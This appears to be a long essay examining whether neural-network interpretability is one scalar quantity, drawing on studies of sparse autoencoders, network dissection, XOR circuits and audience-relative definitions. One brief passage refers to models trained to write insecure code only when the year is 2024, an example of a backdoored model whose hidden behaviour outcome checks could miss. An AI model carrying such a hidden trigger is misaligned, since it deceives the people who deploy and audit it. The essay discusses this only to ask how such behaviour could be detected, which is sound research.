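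In the first test, localizability, participants clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new image. Their score depended on how strongly the feature responded at that point compared with the rest of the image. Colin and colleagues set the score so that a click on a point of average activation gets 0.5. If 60% of the pixels fall below the average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.875.

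The second test, semanticity, asks what the feature represents. Participants wrote a short description, which the researchers scored in two ways. Plausibility is how well the description matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs, according to a model that compares text with images. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants and gave these median scores, with localizability out of 100:

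| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-S and ViT-B rank in the top two on every measure. Across the six networks, localizability correlates with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82, and plausibility correlates with agreement at 0.80. (Participants' confidence in their descriptions was a poor guide to these scores.) Networks score higher on all three measures when their features are active in small, confined regions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, and when they group things into broad categories as people do.

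Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of these measures and performance on three visual tasks. They conclude that interpretability is "an independent, measurable dimension of representation quality". If they are right, this is close to what the scalar view predicts. Pointing and writing are different tasks, scored differently, and their agreeing this well would be surprising if they had nothing in common.

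### How much the agreement shows

Six networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.98, and the interval around 0.80 includes zero.

The claim that interpretability is independent of capability has the same problem. With six networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. Plausibility correlates at −0.77 (*p* = 0.072) with performance at segmentation, which means dividing an image into labelled regions. Colin and colleagues treat this as no link, but they describe the similarly strong correlation of 0.80 between plausibility and agreement (*p* = 0.059) as high. All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, while those with a third task, grouping the parts of an object, are near zero. The data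 do not rule out a substantial trade-off between interpretability and capability.

Three measures are also too few to test for a common factor. A one-factor model has three unknown values and three correlations to match, so it fits almost any set of strong positive correlations. Here, a factor that correlates with localizability at 0.93, plausibility at 0.91 and agreement at 0.88 would reproduce all three. A fourth measure would give six correlations for four unknowns, so the model could fail to fit.

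Much of the correlation among these measures comes from the gap between the two kinds of network. Among the four foundation models alone, the published scores give correlations of about 0.75 between localizability and plausibility, 0.61 between localizability and agreement, and −0.04 between plausibility and agreement. Four models are too few to establish much, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found a similar pattern among sparse autoencoders on one language model. Rankings by different quality metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 when the autoencoders were very different from one another and 0.08 when they were similar. For autoencoders on vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that most pairs of standard metrics correlate at most moderately.

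Two tests could agree only weakly among similar networks even if both measure a single quantity. Suppose each test has independent noise with a variance of 1. If the networks' true values have a variance of 4, the tests correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If the true values are closer together, with a variance of 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2. This weak agreement would still limit what anyone can learn from ranking similar networks.

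The two tests are also less independent than they look. Both use features from the same autoencoders, taken from the same layer, and show participants the same pictures and heatmaps. In both, participants have to work out what the highlighted regions have in common, and van der Maas and colleagues warn that this sort of shared process can make tests correlate. A feature confined to a small region is easier to click on and to describe from these displays. The tests might agree for that reason alone, and such features might be no easier to understand when someone wants to know how the network combines them.

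Both tests cover only single features. Neither has people predict the network's output, trace a circuit or find a hidden flaw. A network could have features that are easy to name but connections between them that nobody can follow.

The study mainly supports one of the five premises behind the scalar view, that sound tests agree, and it does so for one narrow group of tests. It partly supports the premise that any two networks can be ranked. All three measures put ViT-S and ViT-B above the foundation models, but the order within each group differs between measures. The ranking also depends somewhat on the scoring. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

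There is only limited evidence on whether the value stays the same when the same network is described in a new way. The researchers trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, and between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in it. Counting only those features changed no network's localizability by more than 3.3 points out of 100, and only CLIP and DINOv3, which were almost tied, swapped places in the ranking. But participants never saw the second set of features, and both sets came from the same kind of autoencoder.

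The study does not test whether equal differences between scores represent equal differences in localizability. Setting chance at 50 gives the scores a common reference point but does not make the steps between them equal. The study also does not test whether the score depends only on the network. All participants were native English speakers recruited online for sessions of 10 to 13 minutes, and none had to use what they learned to debug a network or decide whether to trust it.

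## Interpretability relative to an audience and a purpose

The volunteers who located and described features of vision transformers had about ten minutes and little training, and they had no decision to make. On the relational view, a network has no interpretability score until details like these are specified, so any statement of the score should include them. Writers who take this view differ on which details matter most. Some emphasize what people want to understand about a model, and others emphasize who those people are or why they need to understand it.

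### Four meanings of the word

In 2016, many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished several things they could mean:

- Simulatability: a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. (Other writers use the word more loosely, for how well a person can predict a model's output from an explanation and an input.)
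- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how training works, for example because they can prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.
- Post-hoc explanation: people can get useful information out of the trained model, such as a caption, a picture or a list of similar cases, even if this does not show how the model works.

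Two models might estimate a patient's risk of a disease. One is a linear model that multiplies the activity of each of 20,000 genes by a weight and adds up the results. The other is a network with four inputs, such as age and blood pressure, then two layers of three units and a single output, so it has 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 24 weights. The network is much more simulatable, because at five seconds per multiplication a person could run it by hand in two minutes, while the linear model would take about 28 hours.

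The linear model is more decomposable. Each of its weights shows how the estimate changes when one named gene becomes more active and the others stay the same, whereas the network's middle units mix all four inputs, and there may be no word for the mixture. The linear model is also more algorithmically transparent, because with a suitable penalty on large weights its training has a single best solution, while the network can end up with different weights if training starts from a different random point. Lipton says deep networks have a clear advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because they learn representations that people can visualise or use to look up similar cases.

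Even the linear model's advantage in decomposability depends on its features. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, and those inputs are harder to understand. Lipton therefore rejects the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks, and asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first.

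Someone who has to check a single prediction by hand needs simulatability, while a biologist looking for genes to study needs decomposability. Because both needs are reasonable, the example is evidence against a single ranking, but it doesn't show that interpretability depends on the audience. Once we choose simulatability as the measure, the network ranks higher for nearly everyone, since a person who multiplies twice as fast would take half as long on both models.

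Choosing one notion of interpretability may still not yield a single quantity. Lipton points out that simulatability itself may divide in two, since a decision tree can be enormous while each prediction uses only a small part of it. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million end points, far too many for a person to take in, but any one prediction takes only 20 answers and is easy to work through.

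### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers of science include the audience in the definition of opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which concerns simulations in fields such as particle physics, defines a process as opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if X does not know at *t* all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies this definition to machine learning. For Zednik, an element is a step or state of the system, and it is relevant to an agent who can cite it to explain another step or the output.

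Zednik infers that no system is opaque in itself. The same network can be opaque to one person and transparent to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it, without any change to its weights. This contradicts the premise that the network alone determines how interpretable it is.

The definition does not allow for degrees of opacity. A system counts as opaque both to someone who knows none of the relevant elements and to someone who knows all but one. One could add degrees by counting, so that knowing 30 of 40 elements scores 0.75, but the count depends on what the elements are. If they were weights, no network would be opaque to developers who have its parameter file, yet Zednik notes that these developers are often the first to ask for explanations. Learned features, physical components and even reasons can also serve as elements, and Zednik considers explanations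 in all these terms legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone.

The time *t* matters when tracking trends in interpretability. Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque to an agent who could not come to know all the relevant elements, and Zednik stresses that this depends on the agent's time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make a network less opaque. If researchers study a small network with the tools of 2020 and a large one with the tools of 2026, any difference between the scores reflects both the change of network and the change of *t*.

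### One loan model, three audiences

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. Creators build it, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions with its help. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose data was used to train the system, and examiners audit it. One of the paper's examples, which Zednik also uses, is a model that assesses loan applications.

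Suppose a bank uses a neural network for this, and its outputs happen to follow a simple rule:

risk = 40 + 5 × late payments + 0.5 × debt ratio − 0.5 × income + 8 if the applicant lives in a certain district,

where the debt ratio is a percentage and income is in thousands. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 50. An applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 40, an income of 30 and an address in the district scores 40 + 5 + 20 − 15 + 8 = 58, so the bank refuses the loan.

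The applicant wants to know what would change the result. Cutting the debt ratio to 24 would lower the score to 50, which is enough to change it. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, call this difference-making intelligibility and point out that it requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. Someone can know that a system computes *x*² − *y*² without knowing which algorithm it uses. For 5 and 3, it might subtract 9 from 25 or multiply 5 + 3 by 5 − 3, both of which give 16.

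An auditor wants to know why living in the district adds eight points. These points decide this case, since the applicant would otherwise have scored 50. The rule does not show whether people in the district repay less often or whether the address is a proxy for ethnicity. In Zednik's terms, this is a question about why the system does what it does, and answering it requires examining the data and the world more than the inside of the network.

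Suppose the bank asks an engineer to remove the effect of the district. The engineer must find out which units carry it and whether changing them would disturb the effect of income. Zhou and Danks call this causal-process intelligibility. They suggest that many discussions of intelligibility focus on this kind alone, although only people with an engineer's goals need it. The rule gives the applicant nearly everything they need and the auditor a good start, but it helps the engineer very little, because the engineer can learn from it what the repaired network should do but not how to repair it.

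Even one person can ask several questions in the same words. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines which question is being asked, partly by supplying a set of alternatives. If the applicant asks why the bank refused this application and not that of a neighbour who differs only in having a debt ratio of 20, the answer is the debt ratio. If the comparison is with a colleague who has identical finances but lives in another district, the answer is the district. The context also determines what sort of answer is relevant, so an engineer may want a cause where an auditor wants a reason. On this view, the refusal has no single best explanation, but once the question is clear, the facts determine whether an answer is correct.

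It is unclear how finely to divide the audience. Zhou and Danks sort people by their goals, so anyone who wants to understand a model's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job. They think there are only a few major types of intelligibility, which would keep the number of scores manageable. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for being too coarse and for not separating what people know from what they need. An auditor, for example, may want as much detail as a developer but lack a developer's training. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) studied people who work with models in industry and found that interpretability depended on their role in the organisation, and that people in different roles negotiated it during a project. If so, even "interpretable to the bank's staff" may be too vague to measure, because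 the staff have different roles.

### A definition that includes the user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make the user part of a mathematical definition. Let *m* be the model, *h* the way a user draws conclusions, and τ a translation from the model's numbers into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user, under that translation, if

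τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*.

Inference equivariance, as Barbiero and colleagues call it, means that the user gets the same result whether they translate the model's answer or translate the input and work out the answer unaided.

Their example is a model that predicts whether a digit, either zero or one, is even. The first input is 1 if the digit is a one, and the second is 1 if it is red. For a zero that is not red, the input is (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user can also translate (0, 0) as "not a one and not red", infer that the digit is a zero and reach the same conclusion that it is even.

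If the routes agree for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable, so Barbiero and colleagues describe interpretability as a spectrum. An obvious score would be the share of inputs on which the routes agree. Suppose a network correctly labels the digits from 0 to 9 as prime or not prime. A user who believes that the primes are the odd numbers will be wrong about 1, 2 and 9, so the network scores 0.7 for this user. It scores 1 for someone who knows what a prime is.

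Barbiero and colleagues note that any function is interpretable in principle, since a suitable *h* and τ always exist. If "interpretable" meant interpretable to some possible user, every network would qualify, so the definition must specify a user to be useful for ranking networks.

Interpretability depends as much on how a model's internal symbols are translated into things in the world as on who is using the model. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an online essay, illustrates this with a small causal model whose variables have everyday names. Replacing the names with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the model then looks much less interpretable. The essay argues that interpretability is about this connection between symbols and the world. A score based only on the mathematics would be the same for both versions of the model.

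The score also depends on which inputs one tries. An image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a short list of concepts instead. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but checking those is enough only if the concepts preserve everything in the image that matters for the task. For most large networks, nobody has such a list, so a score would have to come from a sample of inputs. Which network scores higher could then depend on the sample.

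### Relational but not subjective

Someone who holds the scalar view can accept much of this and reply that many respectable quantities depend on a second thing without being a matter of opinion. Toxicologists, for example, often report how poisonous a substance is as the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and they give a separate figure for each species. Theobromine, a compound in chocolate, poisons dogs at doses that people tolerate.

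The same holds for interpretability. Zhou and Danks ask a factual question, whether a system provides what a person's goals require, and set aside whether it seems intelligible to that person. Tomsett and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues to measure interpretability by how well a particular person or machine performs a particular task. Once we fix the observer and the task, we can again measure interpretability as a number, and people can be wrong about what that number is.

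This reply answers the charge of subjectivity, but it does not show that interpretability is a single quantity. Solubility, for example, depends on the solvent. Table salt dissolves far better than iodine in water, but in hexane, an oily solvent, iodine dissolves and salt hardly does. Each solvent gives an objective ranking, but there is no ranking of the two substances by solubility alone. Chemists can say "soluble" without naming a solvent because they usually mean water.

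Interpretability can depend on the observer and still give a single ranking if all observers put the models in the same order, as they would with the short rule list and the large language model. But observers with different expertise may disagree about the order. A chess player may find a network that evaluates chess positions in terms of pins and open files easier to understand than one that reads X-rays, while a radiologist may find it harder.

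Chemistry also suggests how such reversals could have simple causes. Roughly, substances dissolve well in solvents of similar polarity, a measure of how unevenly electric charge is spread within a molecule. Salt and iodine each have a place on that scale, but neither end of it is "more soluble". Networks might similarly differ in how closely their concepts match those of a given group of people. That match would be a real, measurable property of each network and would help predict who can understand it, but it would not be a degree of interpretability.

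One could also choose a standard observer, as chemists chose water. But any laboratory can obtain pure water at 25 °C, whereas two engineers with the same job title may know very different things. Zednik acknowledges that people in the same role may need different explanations but leaves those differences aside. People also learn during a test, so the tenth network they study may seem easier than the first. A usable standard would have to specify the observers' training, tools and time, and the score would then describe how interpretable networks are to people who meet that standard.

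### What an average over observers hides

Another way to get one number is to average over audiences. Suppose the bank tests its network with each audience. Applicants correctly predict the effect of a change in their finances 90% of the time, auditors find 60% of the biases the bank planted as a test, and engineers repair 20% of known faults. A redesigned network scores 60%, 60% and 50%. Both networks average about 57%, so the redesign seems to have made no difference, although applicants now understand much less and engineers much more.

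The tie depends on giving the three groups equal weight. If there are 10,000 applicants, 3 auditors and 20 engineers, and each person counts equally, the original network scores about 90% and the other about 60%. The engineers then barely affect the result, even though only they can repair the network. No fact about the network determines which weights are right.

An average also makes sense only if more understanding is better, whoever has it. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may worry that applicants will game a system they understand well. Lipton describes how people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which lowers their debt ratio but makes them no more able to repay. The bank and the applicants might therefore disagree about whether the applicants' 90% should raise or lower the overall score.

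Averaging within one group can also hide how much its members' findings overlap. Suppose each of ten auditors finds 20% of the hidden faults in a network. If their successes are independent, the team will find about 89% of the faults, because the chance that all ten miss a fault is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all use the same tool and find the same faults, the team will find only 20%. The average is the same in both cases, but a regulator would have good reason to care about the difference.

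### Whether anyone needs the concept

If the purpose does so much of the work, one may wonder what the word "interpretability" adds. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that it adds less than people think. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few weights, is a correct formal definition of it.
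3. In many cases, people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination.
4. People can pursue those aims in ways that need not involve interpreting the algorithm.
5. Treating interpretability as the goal therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem, and people should discuss the aims directly where they can.

The first two premises are close to Lipton's complaint, but Lipton's remedy was to define the terms more carefully. Definitions such as inference equivariance have since made the first premise less convincing, though each captures only part of what people mean by interpretability. The argument doesn't depend much on that premise, because even a precise concept could be a poor goal if premises 3 and 4 are true.

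Krishnan also argues that the causes of a decision are not the same as a justification for it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares giving a causal account of a network's output to describing how one's neurons are firing when asked for one's reasons. In the loan case, an engineer might trace every step from the address to the refusal without showing that the refusal was fair. The auditor could learn more by comparing loan approval and repayment rates across ethnic groups among people with similar finances. *Justifiability and AI* recommends a similar approach to medical decisions. If a hospital's rule in a flu outbreak is to treat the sickest patients first, one can check whether they got treatment and whether the rule led to large racial disparities.

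*EIS II*, an essay in a series on interpretability for engineers, extends the argument to repairing models. In 2015, Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas. In the essay's fictional sequel, a researcher called Alice carefully traces the neurons and weights responsible, but an edit based on her analysis makes the model label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people, and retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem. Because the outcome is invented, it isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach would work better, but the example does show that someone who ranks models or methods by interpretability alone could overlook a better solution.

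Premise 4 is weakest when people cannot observe the outcome they care about. The auditor can count refusals, but someone testing the models that wrote insecure code only for 2024 could easily have missed the problem. *EIS II* replies that many harms from AI do not involve deception, and that tracing a network's mechanisms is not the only useful way to address those that do. Both points may be right, but they don't show that checking outcomes is enough. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

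People may therefore still need to look inside a network to find hidden behaviour. They can judge a method for doing so by how often it succeeds, which requires a score for that one task but not an overall score for the network.

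## Whether interpretability belongs to the network or to the chosen decomposition

Even when the audience and purpose are fixed, anyone studying the inside of a network has to choose how to divide it into parts. An auditor searching for hidden behaviour could examine single units, the features of a sparse autoencoder or the steps of a proposed algorithm. Each can correctly describe the same computation, but some are much easier to follow than others. An interpretability score may therefore reflect the chosen description as much as the network.

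### Two units and a rotation

Suppose a layer has two units. The first unit's activation is proportional to *a*, the strength of feature A in the input, and the second's is proportional to *b*, the strength of feature B. The next layer computes 2*a* + 5*b*. Someone who examines the units one at a time finds that each responds to exactly one feature.

Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, so that the two units produce

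*u* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* + *b*)/√2.

Each unit now mixes both features. The next layer can undo the rotation by computing (7*v* − 3*u*)/√2, which equals 2*a* + 5*b*.

| Input | Original units | Rotated units | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| B only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 5 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 7 |

A simple score for a unit is the share of its variance that the best single feature explains. If features A and B are independent and have equal variance, each original unit scores 1 and each rotated unit scores 0.5. Rotating the units halves the score without changing any output, so the score violates the premise that redescribing a computation leaves its interpretability the same.

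The example works because both steps are linear. If the layer applies ReLU to the rotated numbers, B alone gives 0 and 0.71, because ReLU replaces the −0.71 with zero. An input with half of each feature also gives 0 and 0.71. The original network outputs 5 for the first input and 3.5 for the second, but later layers now receive the same numbers for both and can't produce different outputs. A rotation before ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. This makes the units special, because they are the coordinates in which the network treats each number separately. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that networks store information in these coordinates the privileged bases hypothesis, and says that most of the evidence for it is indirect.

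Special coordinates are not necessarily readable. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, for example, is a special coordinate. Developers can train a network to be readable in its own basis, as they do with weight-sparse transformers, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

### Rotating a real network

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise places. To score the layer, they collected images in which people had labelled regions with over a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wood and the colour red. They compared the labelled regions with the regions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit's score for a concept is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a unit highlights 100 pixels, lamps cover 140, and they share 40, the score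 is 40/200, or 0.2. A unit that scored above 0.04 for a concept counted as a detector of it, and the layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts that its 256 units detected.

After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer of these detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. As in the two-unit example, if the rest of the network first reverses the rotation, it classifies every image exactly as before. Bau and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers must measure interpretability separately from how well a network tells images apart. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for both rotated networks.

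This result partly supports both sides. The score depends on the coordinates. But if every direction in activation space were equally interpretable, as earlier work had suggested, a rotation would have changed which concepts the units detected but not how many. The number changed because training had aligned concepts with individual units far more often than chance would, and that alignment is a property of the network.

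Scoring every network by its individual units would give the original AlexNet a high score and a rotated copy a low one, even though anyone who found the rotation could interpret the copy just as easily. The low score would reflect which directions people had examined. This method would also penalise any network that keeps its features in superposition, however clear those features are once separated. Concepts missing from the labelled images do not add to the score either, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge.

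### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Sparse autoencoders learn new directions from a network's activations instead of using the network's own units. If every good autoencoder found the same list of features, that list would be an obvious place to measure interpretability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features do not break down into smaller ones).

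"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by "stitching" autoencoders of different sizes, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Stitching adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in error when rebuilding the activations. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the added feature duplicated it. A dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in one of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary rebuilt activations noticeably worse on text where this feature was active.

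Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalises the sum of the feature strengths, so it favours the larger dictionary even though the combined features add no information about colours or shapes. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, they add 2 to the sum, while a single "blue square" direction reproduces the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

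To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary. It broke down 49,152 features into combinations of 2,304 smaller ones, using about four per feature. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary autoencoders about the same size as the meta-SAE.

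These breakdowns explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may not fully capture the Einstein feature. Writing a direction as a sum of parts also does not show that the network uses those parts separately. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a bigger dictionary comes closer to a single correct list of features.

Even at a fixed dictionary size, training does not produce a unique set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its partner pointed in nearly the same direction in both the encoder and the decoder. For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of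 about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

The amount of overlap depends on the kind of autoencoder. ReLU autoencoders that penalise the sum of feature strengths were more stable than the newer TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Earlier studies of ReLU autoencoders with smaller dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

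Two runs can contain different features and still get the same average score. Some unmatched features in the Pythia runs, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had excellent explanations. In the study of six vision transformers, keeping only the features that recurred in a second run barely changed the localizability scores. Unstable features are therefore a serious problem for making a complete inventory of a network, but less so for measuring an average.

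### Comparisons with random baselines

An average can be stable and still reveal little about what the network learned. Researchers test for this by repeating the analysis with something trained, such as the network, replaced by a random version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests narrower controls in addition to randomising the whole network, such as randomising one block or using a checkpoint from partway through training, because each rules out a different explanation for a high score.

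Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead left the network alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one baseline, every feature kept the random direction it started with. In another, random weights determined which inputs activate each feature. A "soft" baseline let the directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

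| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft baseline is not fully random, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a perpendicular direction learned in training. By comparison, two random directions in the Gemma layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The narrow gaps are therefore better evidence that the measures are insensitive than that trained features are no better than random ones. Insensitive measures still make networks difficult to compare. If replacing much of what the autoencoder learned lowers the interpretability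 score by 0.03, a difference of 0.03 between two networks is hard to interpret.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

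The artificial data had a correct decomposition by construction, but most of the tools failed to find it. Dictionaries for real networks may therefore disagree either because no unique decomposition exists or because current autoencoders are bad at finding it.

### Many explanations of one small network

One can separate these possibilities by studying a network small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

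There are several ways to compute XOR. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then returns yes if only the first check succeeds. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and returns yes if either check succeeds. The two methods always give the same answer, but through different steps. When both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first method and both fail in the second.

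Méloux and colleagues' main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which they searched in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit's units could be consistently labeled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving some 45,500 explanations in total. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the same effect as changing the algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

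As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Large language models learn many tasks, so this growth may not hold for them. However, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

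Some of these explanations may be artefacts of a lenient test. A circuit passed if it could do the task alone, even if the complete network does not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests could require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, but they found that preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one. They also question whether explanations have to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

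### Scoring the best decomposition

Someone who holds the scalar view can accept all this and define interpretability in a way that doesn't need a unique decomposition. Let *S*(*N*, *D*) be the score of network *N* when people read it through decomposition *D*. Then define

*I*(*N*) = the highest value of *S*(*N*, *D*) over all permitted decompositions *D*.

The road distance between two towns is the length of the shortest route, so it doesn't depend on which route a traveller takes. Two equally short routes give the same distance.

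Under this definition, rotating a network doesn't change its score if the permitted decompositions include every rotation. The rotated two-unit layer scores 1, just like the original, because one can turn it back 45 degrees before reading it. The rotated AlexNet also keeps its original score. The definition also explains why the same network could look opaque with early tools and clear with a better one.

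In practice, people can only report the best score they have found so far, which may be well below the maximum. Suppose networks A and B score 0.70 and 0.75 with the best tools available, but their true maxima are 0.90 and 0.80. B would then rank above A, even though A has the higher maximum. The gap between 43% and 7–9% on the artificial data suggests that shortfalls of this size are realistic. But this is a measurement problem, and better tools could reduce it.

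Deciding which decompositions to permit is a deeper problem. If a dictionary could be any size, it could have a separate feature for every input, each trivially easy to describe, and every network would score perfectly. A measure therefore has to limit or penalize the dictionary's size. A similar difficulty arises with the translation between a network and an explanation, and there is a theorem about it.

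### Translations that fit anything

Researchers often test whether a network carries out an algorithm by replacing parts of its internal state. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". An algorithm for this task might first work out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then use the order to choose a name. To test whether the network carries out this algorithm, researchers run it on two texts with different orders and copy the part of the state that supposedly holds the order from one run into the other. The test succeeds if the network's answer then matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

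The order might not be stored in any one unit, so a translation converts the activations into new coordinates before the swap and converts them back afterward. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that for each possible answer every layer has some activations that lead to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm.

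The proof relies on each input producing different activations. The translation can therefore identify the input from the activations and map them to the values the algorithm would have at that stage. After a swap, it converts the result into activations that produce the required answer, which the assumptions guarantee exist. The match between the network and the algorithm comes entirely from the translation, much as a sufficiently elaborate codebook can "decode" any message into any other of the same length.

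Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible translations on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. For the task with the names, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, though these models could not do the task at all. Defining interpretability by the best decomposition, with no limit on translations, therefore makes an untrained network perfectly interpretable as running an algorithm for a task it cannot do.

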